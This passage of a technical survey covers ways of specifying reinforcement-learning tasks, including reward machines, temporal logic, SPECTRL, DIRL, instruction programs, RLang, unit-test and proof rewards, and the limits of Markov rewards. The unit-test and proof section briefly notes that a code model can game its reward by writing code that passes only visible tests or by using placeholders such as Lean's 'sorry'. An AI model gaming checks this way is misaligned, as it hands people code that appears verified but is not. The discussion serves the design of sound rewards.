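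Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine, an automaton with rewards attached, as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of states, u₀ is the starting state, and F, which here is not the operator, is a set of terminal states. The function δᵤ gives the next state from the current state and the labels. In a simple reward machine, δᵣ gives a numerical reward from the same inputs. In the general version, δᵣ assigns each machine state a reward function over the environment, which allows rewards such as a small penalty for using a lot of force.

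For the key-and-door robot, the non-terminal states are "no key" and "has key". The terminal states are "done" and "failed", so the episode ends when the robot reaches the door, and the prohibition on water no longer applies after that. The machine gives a reward of 1 on entering "done" and 0 otherwise. When the state is the pair ⟨s, u⟩, the reward depends only on the latest transition, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn a policy π(a | s, u).

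A standard algorithm would treat the reward machine as a black box. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the designer has already written the machine down, so the algorithm can use it to learn more from each step. Their method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), works out, for each real move, what the machine would have done from each of its states.

Suppose the robot does not have the key and moves east from a square next to the door, onto the door. A method called Q-learning keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in state s with the machine in state u. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With all estimates at 0, a learning rate of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the one move produces two updates:

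| Machine state | Reward | Next machine state | New estimate for "east" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key (what happened) | 0 | No key | 0 |
| Has key (counterfactual) | 1 | Done | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

Later, still without the key, the robot moves east onto the square next to the door. The counterfactual estimate for that move becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225, so the robot can learn the route to the door before it has found the key. With ordinary Q-learning, the robot would learn from the same moves only that going to the door without a key earns nothing.

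The made-up experience is valid because the machine's rules are known and a move has the same effect on the environment whatever state the machine is in. If a heavy key slowed the robot down, the environment's state would have to record that the robot was carrying it. CRM would then help less, because the robot could learn little about moving with the key from moves made without it.

CRM converges to an optimal policy if the agent stores its estimates in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. It works only with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from experience that their current policy did not produce. It also requires more computation because it makes one update for each machine state after every step.

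Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM on a simulated cheetah-like robot that had to run back and forth between two points. DDPG, the underlying algorithm, did no better than random on its own after 30 million steps. With CRM, the robot averaged about nine laps per episode. With a hierarchical method, which trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine, it averaged about six. Under those policies, the robot ran to each point at full speed and overshot, for much the same reason that the agent in the locked-room example picked the wrong room. But the hierarchical method did best on a task of running through a series of points in one direction, where speed at one point helps with the next. CRM was unreliable on that task because its counterfactual experiences seldom contained a reward.

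The machine can also supply intermediate rewards through potential-based shaping. Software calculates how much reward is still available from each machine state, ignoring the environment, and uses the negative of this value as the potential Φ. With γ = 0.9, the potentials are −0.9 for "no key", −1 for "has key" and 0 for both terminal states. The added reward, γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), gives the robot 0.9 even for stepping in the water before it has the key. But the robot also gets 0.09 for every step it waits without the key, which adds up to a discounted total of 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 if it waits forever. The discounted total of the added rewards is 0.9 for every run, so the robot can only do better by reaching the door with the key. Shaping sped up CRM on the grid tasks but did not help in the continuous environments.

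### Measuring how nearly a run succeeds

A formula can also yield a number, often called a robustness value, that measures how well a run satisfies it. Signal temporal logic (STL) is related to LTL, but its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the distance to the door is below 1", and its operators can have time limits. Truncated LTL applies a similar idea to finite runs of a robot. In both, "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. "Eventually" takes the maximum over time, "always" takes the minimum, and "not" reverses the sign. A positive value means the run satisfies the formula.

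*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2019) uses scores that are easy to compute by hand. The score for reaching a point is 1 minus the distance to it, so being less than 1 away counts as reaching it. The score for avoiding a region is the distance to that region. Distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps.

Put the key at (0, 4), the door at (6, 4) and a pond in the rectangle from (2, 2) to (4, 6). The robot goes to the key and then passes below the pond to the door:

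| Position | Reach key | Reach door | Avoid pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −3.0 | −5.0 | 2.0 |
| (0.2, 3.7) | **0.7** | −4.8 | 1.8 |
| (1.5, 1.0) | −2.0 | −3.5 | 1.0 |
| (3.0, 1.6) | −2.0 | −2.0 | **0.4** |
| (5.9, 3.5) | −4.9 | **0.5** | 1.9 |

The best key score is 0.7, the best door score after it is 0.5, and the lowest pond score is 0.4. The robustness value is min(0.7, 0.5, 0.4) = 0.4, and the run succeeds. If the robot had stopped at (3.0, 1.6), the value would have been −2, and if it had stopped at (1.5, 1.0), −3.5. A learner that has never reached the door can use these values to tell which attempt came closer. A reward given only for success would score both failures as 0.

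A minimum also discards a lot of information. Getting closer to the key would not change the value of 0.4, because the pond determines it. The choice of units can also affect the scores. In one of Jothimurugan and colleagues' tasks, the robot must avoid an obstacle and keep some fuel, so the minimum compares a distance with a quantity of fuel. Changing the unit of fuel would not change which runs satisfy the specification, but it could change which run scores higher.

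### SPECTRL

Using the robustness value directly as the reward leaves the memory problem unsolved, because a policy that sees only the robot's position cannot tell which subtask comes next. SPECTRL, the tool that Jothimurugan and colleagues built, combines robustness values with an automaton. The user writes specifications in a small language with four constructs: *achieve* b, φ *ensuring* b, φ₁; φ₂ (one task after the other) and φ₁ *or* φ₂. The robot's task becomes:

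(achieve key; achieve door) ensuring dry

A compiler turns the formula into a task monitor, an automaton with registers that store numbers. One register stores the score for the key at the moment the robot counts it as reached, another does the same for the door, and a third stores the lowest score so far for staying dry. A run that completes the task gets the smallest of the three as its reward. The policy observes the monitor's state and registers, and decides when to count a subtask as complete. For example, the robot could count the key as reached at a distance of 0.9, for a score of 0.1, or go closer first to get a higher score.

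Unfinished runs receive a shaped reward:

R = α + 2Cᵤ(d − D) + Cₗ

Here α measures how close the run came to the next stage, d is the number of stages completed, and D is the total number of stages. Cᵤ is an upper limit on the size of α, and Cₗ is a lower limit on the reward for finishing. A simplified monitor that ignores the water has two stages, with Cᵤ = 10 and Cₗ = 0. A robot that never got closer than 4 to the key has α = −3 and scores −3 − 40 = −43. A robot that found the key and got within 3 of the door has α = −2 and scores −2 − 20 = −22. Since α lies between −10 and 10, a run that finds the key never scores below one that doesn't, and every run that completes the task scores above 0.

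This shaping preserves the ranking of completed runs, and in a deterministic environment it preserves the optimal policy. In a random environment, a policy's value is an average over runs, so changing the gaps between runs' rewards can change which policy has the highest average. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that the method still worked well in their noisy simulations.

The experiments covered seven specifications for a simulated robot moving in two dimensions. SPECTRL came close to 100% success in every run on the first five and in four of five runs on the last two. Truncated LTL, with the robustness value as its reward and no monitor, did about as well on several short tasks but poorly on the three longest. In those, the robot had to pass through the point (5, 0) after visiting another place, and the right move from (5, 0) depended on whether it had already visited that other place.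 SPECTRL without the shaped reward also did poorly, particularly on long sequences.

### DIRL

A specification can offer a choice of routes without indicating which one is feasible. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot in a building with nine rooms. The robot starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach either the top-left or the bottom-right room, then the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle. The specification allows either route, but there is no direct way from the bottom-right room to the top-right one.

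The DIRL method converts a SPECTRL specification into a graph. Each node is a region to reach, and each edge is a subtask with its own safety condition. DIRL trains a separate policy for an edge, estimates its probability of success P by sampling, and sets the edge's length to −log P. It then uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest route. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the robot reaches the top-left room 90% of the time and continues successfully from there 80% of the time, the route's length is 0.105 + 0.223 = 0.328, and its success rate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. This is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the specification, because the robot might also satisfy it another way.

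DIRL alternates between training and search. It trains the policy for an edge only when the search needs that edge's weight. Training starts from the states where the earlier policies finish, because a policy trained only from the middle of a room might fail if the previous one leaves the robot in a corner.

Jothimurugan and colleagues tried five specifications of increasing length in a 16-room environment. DIRL learned all five, and the number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. None of the other methods, including SPECTRL and two reward-machine algorithms, learned any specification longer than the second. DIRL also did better on tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to grasp a block, lift it and move it to a target.

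These gains depend on assumptions that a physical robot may not meet. DIRL needs to restart the simulation from any state it has seen before, though Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest using the learned policies to return to those states instead. It also follows a single route through the graph, even if another would be better from some parts of a region. And since each policy is trained only to complete its own edge, its training doesn't reward finishing in a position that makes the next edge easier.

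### Who supplies the propositions?

Every method above requires the truth value of each atomic proposition at each step. SPECTRL also requires a score for how close each one is to being true. Supplying these is the main burden of using formulas. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) states that nearly all deep reinforcement-learning systems for formal languages rely on hand-written labelling functions.

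Li and colleagues instead learn the labelling function from recorded runs in which every state carries the correct labels. They train a neural network to predict the labels, and any reward machine that uses those propositions can then be interpreted in the environment. To learn a new task, the agent acts, labels what it observes, updates the machine's state and computes its own reward, without outside feedback on whether it has succeeded.

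Random exploration would rarely open a drawer and lift a box, so the method also learns how close each state is to making each proposition true or false. These estimates, called primitive value functions, serve a similar purpose to the distances in SPECTRL, but nobody has to write them. Two per proposition are enough, because the system combines them with the same minimum and maximum rules. For a transition that requires "red and triangle", it takes the smaller of the values for "red" and "triangle". This can be too optimistic, because the result will be high when a red circle and a green triangle are both nearby, even if the only red triangle is far away. The estimates are used only as shaping rewards, which in theory leave the optimal policy unchanged. In their experiments, however, Li and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping term because this worked much better, although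 doing so loses some of the theoretical guarantees.

The experiments used two environments, GeoGrid and DrawerWorld. GeoGrid is an eight-by-eight grid with six coloured circles and triangles, and its training data were 5,000 runs of 100 random moves each. DrawerWorld is a simulated robot gripper with two drawers and three boxes, and its training data were 350 runs in which a person controlled the robot. Nobody deliberately handled more than one box in a run.

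The table gives average returns, scored with the true labels. One comparison method learned to predict the rewards for these particular tasks without a reward machine. Another learned to imitate the recorded runs, given an LTL formula describing each one. The maximum return is 1, except for the two tasks marked with an asterisk, where the agent earns 1 for each repetition or step.

| Task | Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Same, without shaping | Direct reward prediction | Imitation with LTL |
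|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, then blue triangle | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Same sequence, repeated* | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 | 0.03 |
| All six objects, in colour order | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| One object of each colour in order, avoiding triangles | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 | −0.84 |
| Hold up the red box* | 1,538 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find and lift the green box | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues also report that the gripper learned to pick up all three boxes in turn, which no recording had shown. The direct reward predictor did badly. In DrawerWorld, its agent earned high rewards by the predictor's own estimate but almost none by the true labels. The predictor had to learn what each whole task looked like from very few successful examples, whereas a network that predicts single propositions can learn from nearly every recorded state.

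The experiments used a lot of data by some standards. The GeoGrid recordings contain about 500,000 labelled states, and each new task took a further 2.5 to 20 million steps of practice in the simulator. A hand-written function produced the training labels, so the experiments show that an agent can learn the propositions from labels, but not that the labels are easy to obtain. Li and colleagues suggest human annotation as an alternative and leave it to future work. The agent would also have difficulty detecting errors in the labels. If the network mistakes a half-open drawer for a closed one, the mistake affects every task that mentions the drawer. In a task that requires closing it, the agent will reward itself while the drawer is still half open.

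## How does an agent learn a task from a program?

A program can specify a task in two ways. An instruction program sets out the steps to take, with branches and loops for different circumstances. A checking program examines what the agent did and computes whether, or how well, it succeeded. A person has to know a way of doing the task to write an instruction program. If they can only recognise success, they can still write a checking program, but the agent then has to find a way of doing the task.

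For the key-and-door robot, an instruction program could look like this:

```python
def run():
    if not holding("key"):
        fetch("key", avoid="water")
    go_to("door", avoid="water")
```

The `passes` function for this task, which checks a recording of the run, is a checking program. The version below runs after every step and returns a reward, and the simulator ends the episode when `over` becomes true:

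```python
def reward(labels, memory):
    if "water" in labels:
        memory["over"] = True
        return 0
    if "key" in labels:
        memory["has_key"] = True
    if memory["has_key"] and "door" in labels:
        memory["over"] = True
        return 1
    return 0
```

The instruction program has to repeat the ban on water in every call because the ban applies throughout the run and is not a step of its own. If someone adds a third errand and forgets `avoid="water"`, the robot may enter water on the way. In the checking program, one test covers the whole run, but the program doesn't specify what the robot should do first. The instruction program is also incomplete because it uses `holding`, `fetch` and `go_to` without defining them. In the systems below, neural networks learn to do most of what such names describe.

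### Following a program step by step

Sun, Wu and Lim (2020), in *Program Guided Agent*, trained an agent to follow instruction programs in a grid game modelled on Minecraft. The agent can mine wood, iron and gold, build bridges and sell goods to merchants. Here is a short program in the language they designed for it:

```
if is_there[River]:
    mine(Wood)
    build_bridge()
while env[Gold] > 0:
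    mine(Gold)
    sell(Gold)
```

An interpreter, ordinary rule-based software, works through the program line by line. At a condition such as `is_there[River]`, it queries a perception module, a network that takes the game as input and returns true or false. At a subtask such as `mine(Wood)`, it passes control to the policy, which chooses the moves. If there is a river, the policy first gets wood and builds a bridge. It then mines and sells gold until none is left on the map.

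Only the perception module and the policy have to learn. Sun and colleagues first trained the perception module on queries paired with correct answers. They then trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 given only when the agent completed the whole program. The policy receives each subtask as ten numbers, so `place(Iron, 3, 5)` becomes [0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 3, 5]. The first five numbers identify the action, the next three the material, and the last two the location. Early in training the agent completes only simple programs, but the subtasks it learns from them also occur in longer ones.

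To compare programs with English, Sun and colleagues randomly generated 4,000 training programs and 500 test programs, plus 500 harder ones about twice as long. They asked annotators to translate them all into colloquial English. The comparison agents were single networks that read the whole instruction and chose the moves directly. LSTMs and transformers are standard networks for reading sequences, and a Tree-RNN follows the nesting of the program's lines. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

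| Agent | Instructions | Test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | English | 54.9% | 32.4% |
| Transformer | English | 52.5% | 38.2% |
| LSTM | Program | 56.7% | 38.8% |
| Transformer | Program | 49.4% | 40.9% |
| Tree-RNN | Program | 50.1% | 42.2% |
| Interpreter, perception module and policy | Program | 94.0% | 91.8% |

The single networks did about as well with English as with programs on the ordinary test, so the form of the instructions explains little of the gap. The division of labour probably explains most of it. The interpreter keeps exact track of its position in the program, which may be why doubling the program's length made so little difference. The single networks received the correct answers to all possible queries at every step, even during testing, so perception did not limit their performance. Using programs still helped, since an interpreter like this one cannot run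 English.

The comparison also put English at a disadvantage, because some of the translations were ambiguous and the agent had to do what the original program required, even if the sentence suggested something else. The results are also from 2020, so we can infer little from them about how well an agent built on a current language model would follow the same sentences.

A year later, *ProTo* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) replaced the separate modules with one transformer that learns to execute the program's lines. Fixed rules still move a pointer from line to line, and each subtask has a hand-written ending condition. For example, `mine(Gold)` ends when the agent has mined a piece of gold. The table shows completion rates for agents trained on reward alone.

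| Test programs | Plain transformer | Program Guided Agent | ProTo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.1% | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| More than 80 tokens | 41.2% | 86.1% | 91.2% |
| More than four branches or loops | 40.8% | 89.7% | 95.0% |

When Zhao and colleagues also trained ProTo on correct step-by-step executions from a hand-coded planner, it completed 94.4% of the long programs and 96.3% of the complex ones. All of these programs were random samples from the grammar, and people may write quite different ones. Zhao and colleagues tested only 500 human-written programs, which volunteers wrote to ask questions about photographs. ProTo answered 70.3% of these questions correctly, compared with 59.5% for an earlier model.

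### Naming the steps without defining them

The interpreter, the queries and the ending conditions all take work to build. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) asked how much of this an agent can do without. A policy sketch is only a list of subtask names, such as "get wood, use workbench" for making planks. The agent isn't told what the names mean and gets a reward only when it finishes the whole task.

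Andreas and colleagues give each name b its own network, π_b, called a subpolicy. It can choose any ordinary action or a special STOP action, which passes control to the next subpolicy in the sketch. After a batch of attempts, the algorithm updates the weights θ_b of each subpolicy:

θ_b ← θ_b + (α / D) Σ ∇log π_b(aᵢ | sᵢ) (qᵢ − c_τ(sᵢ))

The sum covers the steps at which that subpolicy was in control, α is the learning rate and D is the batch size. qᵢ is the return after step i, and c_τ(sᵢ) is the expected return from that state in task τ. If an action led to more reward than expected, the update makes it more likely. A separate network estimates the expected return for each task, because getting wood can lead to different returns in different tasks.

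The robot learns what a subpolicy's name means from the tasks that share it. Suppose the robot has two sketches, "fetch key, open door" and "fetch key, open chest". Both tasks train the "fetch key" subpolicy, and the useful behaviour they have in common is going to the key. With only one of these tasks, the robot would learn very little about what each name means, because the first subpolicy could stop immediately and the second could do the whole task.

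Andreas and colleagues start with the shortest sketches, because an agent that begins with random moves almost never completes a task of four or five steps. They add longer sketches once the agent does well on all the current tasks. Agents given sketches learned better than agents that had to discover the steps unaided. A sketch takes little effort to write, and someone who can't program could do it. But it has no branches, and it doesn't define success, so somebody still has to write code that recognises a finished plank.

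### Finding the steps from a goal

An instruction program with branches takes longer to write. In *Hierarchical Control of Situated Agents through Natural Language* (Zhou, Yin and Neubig, 2021), an agent does household chores in a simulator using a library of Python procedures, such as one for heating an object in the microwave. One of the researchers, a graduate student proficient in Python, wrote the ten procedures in about two hours, but then had to revise the library to account for requirements such as closing a laptop before picking it up. Another programmer, who had never seen the chores, wrote very similar procedures after looking at 21 examples.

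Two hours is not much for a library that serves many tasks, but the work increases when the agent can't see all of its surroundings, because the program has to cover every situation the agent might meet. In *Program Synthesis Guided Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observed Environments*, Yang, Inala and colleagues (2021) therefore ask the user only for a goal, such as "have at least one gem", and software writes the instruction program.

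In one version of the Minecraft-like game, the agent sees only two squares in each direction, though it remembers what it has already seen. A generative network makes three guesses about the rest of the map. A solver looks for a program that reaches the goal in as many of these guesses as possible, trying short programs first. The agent follows the program for 20 steps, and then the process repeats with the new information.

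In one example, the guessed maps show a gem nearby, so the first program is "get gem". After 20 steps the agent hasn't found one, but it has seen enough for the network to predict that the gem is behind a stone barrier. The next program is "get wood, use workbench, get iron, use factory, use axe, get gem", which has the agent build an axe to break through the stone.

This agent completed 70% of test tasks within the time limit. An agent with the correct program for the real map completed 76%, and one without any program completed 22%. Replacing the trained network with random guesses reduced the score to 48%, so the quality of the guesses mattered. In a second game, about unlocking boxes, the agent scored 90%, compared with 97% for the one with the correct program and 85% for the one without a program, so the program helped much less.

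A goal like "have at least one gem" is a very short checking program that takes almost no time to write, but the user also has to describe the effect of every available step once for each game. For "get wood", the user specifies that the agent moves to a connected zone, the wood in that zone falls by one, and the agent's supply rises by one.

### Reward code and RLang

Reward code is a checking program that outputs numbers, and those numbers are part of the task. In the robot's reward function above, a run through water earns nothing. Suppose the programmer instead subtracts 0.1 for each wet step and lets the robot continue. The robot has the key, γ is 0.9, and the dry route to the door takes 12 steps, so that route is worth 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. A six-step route that is wet only on the third step is worth 0.9⁵ − 0.1 × 0.9², or about 0.51, so the robot will learn to wade.

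A penalty above about 0.34 would solve the problem on this map. If the dry route took 20 steps, the penalty would have to exceed 0.56. The code therefore takes only minutes to write, but finding numbers that work can take many rounds of training. The policy must also be able to observe `has_key`, just as it must observe the state of a reward machine. (Language models can now write reward code from a sentence, which saves typing but still leaves somebody to check the numbers.)

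An agent given only reward code has to discover everything else by trial and error, including facts the programmer could easily have supplied. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2023) designed *RLang*, a language for writing such facts down. An RLang program can describe rewards, the effects of actions, forbidden actions, useful subtasks or a rough policy. It can also be incomplete, and a query about anything it doesn't cover returns "unknown".

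One example is Lava-Gap, a small grid on which a robot has to reach a goal without falling into lava, and where a third of its moves fail. The program is fewer than 30 lines long. It gives the change in coordinates for each move, specifies that walls block movement, and sets the reward at −1 for lava, 1 for the goal and 0 elsewhere. The agent uses the program to plan before it takes any steps, then uses the plan to set its starting estimates for Q-learning. It earned high returns early in training, whereas an agent without the program typically has to fall into the lava many times first. The movement rules don't account for failed moves, but they were still accurate enough to help.

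A rough policy can help even more. In Mountain Car, a weak car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb out. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues wrote a five-line policy that pushes the car left when it is moving left and pushes it right otherwise. The policy scored −119 on average, close to the −110 that counts as solving the task.

Much of an RLang program is therefore advice rather than a specification of the task. In Lava-Gap, the environment gives the rewards whether or not the program mentions them. A false statement about rewards or movement would mislead the agent at first, but the agent could learn to correct it. A mistake in a list of forbidden actions could be more serious, because the agent might never try the right move.

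The statements are short, but names such as `in_lava` need definitions too. In a simulator, these definitions can refer directly to the robot's coordinates. With camera images, someone may have to supply a trained classifier, so the difficulty of building a labelling function returns.

### Unit tests as a reward

When a language model writes code, the checking program is usually a set of unit tests. Each test runs the code on one input and compares the result with the correct answer. In a typical training setup, the model reads a problem in English, writes a solution, and receives a reward of 1 if the solution passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

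As in training with rubrics, the algorithm often compares each solution's reward with its group's average. If 4 of 16 solutions pass, the average is 0.25. The passing solutions are 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the failing ones are 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every solution is average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems have to be neither too hard nor too easy for the model.

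Tests are fairly easy to write because their author only needs to know the right answer for particular inputs, and many software projects already have them. But a wrong program can pass them. Suppose the problem is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests require 7 for [7, 2, 5] and 4 for [4]. A program that always returns the first number passes both and earns the full reward. A third test, requiring 9 for [1, 9], would catch this program, but other wrong programs would still pass. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, kept unit tests hidden from the models they evaluated, because a model that sees the tests can easily write code that works only on those tests.

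### Proofs as a check

A formal specification can cover every possible input. Here is one for the largest number in a list, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker:

```
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
    requires |xs| > 0
    ensures m in xs
    ensures forall x :: x in xs ==> x <= m
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which limits the inputs to lists that are not empty. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which say that the result must be in the list and that no number in the list may exceed it. These lines don't describe how to find the number. The programmer or the model writes the code along with a proof that it meets the specification for all allowed inputs, and software checks the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, treats a verified program as an implementation, a specification and a proof.

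Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications in three languages and asked language models to write the code and proofs for them, a task they call vericoding. In one problem, the model has to write code that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The postcondition requires the value of the result to equal the sum of the values of the inputs. After each failed attempt, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually with a limit of five attempts.

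| Language | Success rate, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers for much of the proof, while in Lean the model must build the proof step by step, which probably explains part of the difference. The sets of problems also differed, so the table is not a strict ranking of the languages. Success at a simpler task, proving that existing Dafny code is correct, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Language models have improved a lot since September 2025, so today's rates are probably higher. Adding an English description to the formal specification made no significant difference, which suggests that the specification already contained most of what the models could use.

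The proof checker's result can serve as a reward of 1 or 0, like a test result. Bursuc and colleagues did not train any models this way, so their results show only how often existing models could have earned the reward. A designer who uses this reward has to block some shortcuts, such as Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues reject any solution that uses `sorry` or similar tricks.

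The specification can also be wrong. If we delete `ensures m in xs` from the Dafny example, a program can return the sum of the numbers' absolute values. No number in the list exceeds that sum, so the program provably meets the specification but is useless. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their specifications by hand, they found a few with trivial solutions. Automatic translation between languages had caused some of these, and human authors had left out requirements in others. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes automatic checks for postconditions that are missing or trivially true.

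Until recently, most of the work in formal verification went into the proof. Bursuc and colleagues say verification is rare because it takes much more human labour than programming. If models write the proofs, people will still have to make sure that the specification is complete. Three lines were enough to specify the largest number in a list, but a specification for a payroll system would have to include every rule about overtime, tax and sick leave.

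## Which tasks can each form express, and which of those can be learned?

Forms of specification can be compared by which sets of event sequences they can accept, or by which rankings of policies they can produce. Automata can accept every set of finite sequences that linear temporal logic (LTL) can, and some that it cannot, but LTL and reward machines can each produce rankings that the other cannot. Some tasks, however, can be stated in one line but are impossible to learn with any guarantee.

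### Counting events

Suppose the robot must press a switch an even number of times and then go to the door. A reward machine can track this with two states, "even" and "odd". Each press moves the machine to the other state, and reaching the door while the machine is in "even" earns a reward of 1.

No LTL formula can state this task with only the propositions *press* and *door*. If the robot presses the switch at each of the first n steps and then goes to the door, a formula with m "next" operators has the same truth value for every n greater than m. These values include m + 1 and m + 2, one of which is even and the other odd, so no such formula can separate even from odd numbers of presses.

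The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. A single proposition depends only on the current step, which is a press in every run. The operators ¬ and ∧ combine truth values that already agree. X moves one step along, so each X uses up one press. For φ U ψ, we compare a run with the same run plus one extra press at the start. By the progression rule, φ U ψ is true on the longer run if ψ is true there, or if φ is true there and φ U ψ is true on the shorter run. By induction, φ and ψ each have the same truth value on both runs. If ψ is true, both runs satisfy φ U ψ. If φ and ψ are both false, neither does. If only φ is true, φ U ψ has the same truth value on the longer run as on the shorter one. The argument also works for finite recordings, so LTLf has the same limitation.

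An extra proposition can remove the problem. If the switch toggles a lamp that starts off, F(door ∧ ¬lamp) is enough, because the lamp is off exactly when the number of presses is even. The tasks a formula can express therefore depend partly on the labelling function.

Automata have a limit of their own. Suppose a robot must make as many deliveries as pickups. A program can check this with one variable:

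```python
def all_delivered(recording):
    held = 0
    for labels in recording:
        if "pickup" in labels:
            held += 1
        if "delivery" in labels:
            held -= 1
    return held == 0
```

An automaton with ten states cannot tell for every recording whether it is balanced. There are eleven possible counts from 0 to 10 pickups, so at least two of them must leave the automaton in the same state, perhaps 3 and 7. If three deliveries follow, it has to treat both runs alike, though only the first is balanced. An automaton with more states fails in the same way on longer recordings. In practice, if a robot can carry at most five parcels, the automaton needs only seven states, one for each load from 0 to 5 and one for failure.

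A real computer also has finite memory, but its program doesn't need to change when the robot gets a bigger trolley. However, software can always determine whether two automata accept the same recordings, while no software can do this for every pair of programs.

### Three acceptable policies out of four

If a learner always finds the best policy, the reward only has to rank the right policy first. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, point out that a Markov reward can do this for any single deterministic policy, for example by giving 1 when the agent does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise. But learners in complex environments usually don't find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

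Abel and colleagues show how this can fail with only two states and two actions. To make their example concrete, suppose a robot alternates between two rooms, starting in the left one, and either cleans or rests on each visit. Of its four deterministic policies, only resting in both rooms is unacceptable.

Let c₁ be the discounted total reward for cleaning on every visit to the left room, and r₁ the total for resting there. Let c₂ and r₂ be the corresponding totals for the right room.

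| Left room | Right room | Value of the policy | Value with 1 point per cleaning, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | c₁ + c₂ | 10.00 |
| Clean | Rest | c₁ + r₂ | 5.26 |
| Rest | Clean | r₁ + c₂ | 4.74 |
| Rest | Rest | r₁ + r₂ | 0 |

If the three acceptable policies are all optimal, the first two rows are equal, so c₂ = r₂. The first and third rows are also equal, so c₁ = r₁. The last row then equals the first, so resting in both rooms is optimal too.

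This result depends on requiring the acceptable policies to tie. If they only need to score higher than the unacceptable one, giving a point for each cleaning works, as the last column shows. The robot will then clean both rooms, which is acceptable but might waste its battery if one clean room would have been enough.

If the task is instead to clean exactly one room, allowing unequal values doesn't help. The two middle rows always add up to the same total as the first and last rows, so the middle two cannot both be higher than each of the other two. A reward machine solves the problem by remembering the robot's previous choice and giving a reward of 1 whenever the next choice differs. The two policies that clean one room then score 9, and the other two score 0.

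Such cases also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all of their settings, some of these sets had no suitable Markov reward, and such failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. It runs in polynomial time but requires the environment's transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

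### Fairness, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate identify three broad classes of task that Markov rewards mostly cannot express. In one class, the designer has several objectives. Suppose a courier robot serves two customers, and the designer wants the worse-served customer to get as many parcels as possible. One policy delivers 10 parcels to Ann and none to Bob, another does the reverse, and a third tosses a coin at the depot and delivers 5 to each on average. The designer prefers the third. But whatever the weights on Ann's and Bob's parcels, the third policy's weighted total is halfway between the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

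Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards, a fixed weighted sum of those rewards can do so too. Apart from degenerate cases, a Markov reward therefore cannot express tasks such as helping the worst-off customer, giving one objective strict priority over another, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold.

Another class concerns risk. A designer may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total. The guaranteed option is then worth √5, about 2.24, and the gamble is worth half of √11, about 1.66. A Markov reward cannot produce this square root, because the second gain has to count for less than the first and the reward cannot reflect what the agent has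 already earned. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions the same way, their totals can differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. The theorem assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all applications satisfy.

A program can get around this by storing the running total and giving its square root as the reward at the end of the episode, provided the policy can observe the total. Skalse and Abate also mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached by only one route. They don't think it helps much, because building the reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment. Text generation seems to be a favourable case, though, since only one route leads to each text and the effect of adding a word is known.

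Skalse and Abate call the remaining class modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot breaks this rule if a door locks behind it, even if it had no reason to go back. For any one environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. But no single Markov reward works in every environment, unless the task depends on the environment only in trivial ways. LTL has the same limitation, because its formulas describe only what actually happens. Other temporal logics, such as computation tree logic, can express many statements about what is possible. A program that checks recordings would also need a map or a simulator, since a recording doesn't show whether the door would have opened.

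The usual method of writing one reward and maximising its expected total fails for such tasks, but agents may still be able to learn them. Skalse and Abate cite specialised algorithms for all three classes.

### Comparing 17 formalisms

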